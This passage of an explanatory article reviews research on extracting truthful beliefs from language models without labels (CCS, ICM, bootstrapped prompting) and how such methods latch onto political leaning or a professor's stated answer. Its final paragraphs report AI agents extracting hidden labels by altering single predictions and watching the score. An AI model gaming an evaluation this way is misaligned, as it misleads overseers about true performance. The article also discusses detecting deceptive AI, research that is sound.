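| Punctuation | The marked solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | stays within 5 points |
| Tense | The marked solution is in the past or future tense | stays within 2 points |

The results for punctuation and tense are reassuring because they show that these methods don't pick out just any pattern in the data. Agreement with the professor is a more serious rival labeling. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school math problem is usually right, so a model trained on such text would likely connect the two. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar feature in their experiments with Alice, whose stated opinion misled CCS.

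Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement does more damage because it is more salient to the model. That is plausible, but they infer salience from the damage and don't measure it separately, so a developer can't use the explanation to predict which features will cause problems in a new dataset. Laurito and colleagues had proposed normalizing groups of similar prompts separately as a remedy for Banana and Shed, but this did not noticeably help with the professor.

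### When the prompt asks for something else

The political test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. The prompt contained either the claim that the statement was left-wing or the claim that it was factually correct, and a question about whether that claim was true.

Every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt asked about leaning. Nearly all of them still did when the prompt asked about correctness, and the only exceptions were combinations of many principal components.

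The researchers repeated the test with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its sexual explicitness, or better.

| Prompt asks for | Most methods' labels follow | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Political leaning | Combinations of principal components |
| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, at least as closely | Bootstrapped prompting |

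No method avoided both rival labelings. A developer who tested only on political statements would have chosen a method that failed on the comments, and vice versa.

These datasets are more realistic than math problems with added punctuation, because the competing features were already in the text. But the methods may fail on political statements partly because the model lacks the relevant information. A small model may have no information about whether a claim about a state budget is correct but still represent which party would make it. In that case, no method could recover much about the claim's truth from the model.

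A developer could detect this failure without any correct labels. If a method produces nearly the same labels when prompted about facts as when prompted about political leaning, at least one set must be wrong, because the two concepts are different. But someone has to think of the rival concept and ask about it.

### Confident answers where no true label exists

Some questions have no correct answer. In a test on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with value judgments, such as a claim that the right to bear arms should be treated as part of personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and value judgments in the middle.

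They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. If M is the set of scores for math and V is the set for value judgments,

relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / [½ Var(M) + ½ Var(V) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of V)²]

Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose half the math scores are +1 and half are −1.

| Scores for value judgments | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
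| All 0, which expresses no opinion | 100% |
| Half +1 and half −1, as confident as for math | 50% |
| All +2, which separates politics from math | 33% |

Every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. If the two averages are equal, a score below 60% means the variance for value judgments is more than two-thirds of that for math. Some of these methods still did well on math, with AUCs above 0.8.

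The methods went wrong in different ways. CCS separated the math problems from the political claims, an easy pattern to find in such an artificial mixture. Bootstrapped prompting was good at math but treated value judgments as ordinary facts. Canavan and colleagues report that it labeled all the liberal answers as correct, which no one could have known from its math results alone.

Some projects use label-free methods because correct labels are hard to define, and the result matters for them. For instance, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, partly because people disagree about moral frameworks. A consistent and confident set of labels on such questions might reflect one political outlook in the training text.

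### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. One was to combine up to 256 probes, in the hope that some followed the truth. They used either random directions or the leading principal components. They added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the current combination on at least half the items.

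Like a majority vote among reporters, this fails if most of the probes share an error, such as tracking political leaning. Reversing the probes that disagree with the majority then strengthens the wrong answer.

The other remedy was to add easy items with known labels, again comparisons of two numbers. The researchers trained some probes to minimize both the CCS loss on the hard items and the errors on the easy ones. They also combined probes, weighting each by its AUC on the easy items, in proportion to e^((AUC − 0.5)/0.1). A probe with an AUC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

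Easy labels should reduce the influence of a probe that detects only political leaning, because political leaning doesn't help with comparing numbers. But they can't exclude a probe with a grue-like labeling, which follows truth for numbers and political leaning for politics.

The remedies sometimes helped, but not reliably. Combining principal components worked on the political statements but not on the online comments. On the mixed set, weighting the components by the easy items gave a method less accurate at math than it could have been.

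Both models tested were open Llama models that answered without written reasoning, and they are well behind the best systems of late 2026. The researchers also tested no method that fine-tunes a model, although ICM's best results came from fine-tuning. Larger or fine-tuned models might do better. On the other hand, the researchers gave the probes help that a real user wouldn't have, using correct labels to choose which layer to read and, for the label-free probes, to decide which end of the probe meant "true".

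### Failures that nobody would see

Without the correct labels that exposed these failures, a developer sees only a set of answers and a measure of how well they fit together. Labels that follow political leaning can score very well on that measure. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method could pass every standard benchmark and then fail in use, with no sign of the failure until the damage was done.

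When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM, they saw how hard such a failure can be to detect. On the task of choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 items. They could have reported the peak accuracy, but nobody could have identified the peak without the correct answers.

In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one researcher wrote that the important test would be a case where an AI knows what people want to hear and believes something else. The professor's answer is fairly close to such a case, but an opinion stated in a prompt is easier to notice than a mistake that most people share.

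Newer work has found stronger methods by using hidden labels to search for them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), described AI agents that looked for ways to train a model using only a weaker model's labels. On the task of choosing the better of two chat replies, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, one of them label-free. The best method closed 23% of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy that correct labels would give. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of it in five days.

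One of the agents' methods, which closed 93% of the gap, started with a CCS probe. The method used the weaker model's labels to decide which end of the probe meant "true", then trained mostly on items where the probe and those labels agreed. So CCS can be useful when another source supplies the information it lacks.

But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score based on the correct labels, so those labels guided the choice of method even though the method never trained on them. Some agents also worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and watching whether the score rose. The agents' best method transferred to math and coding tasks, while another worked on math but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own data, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.
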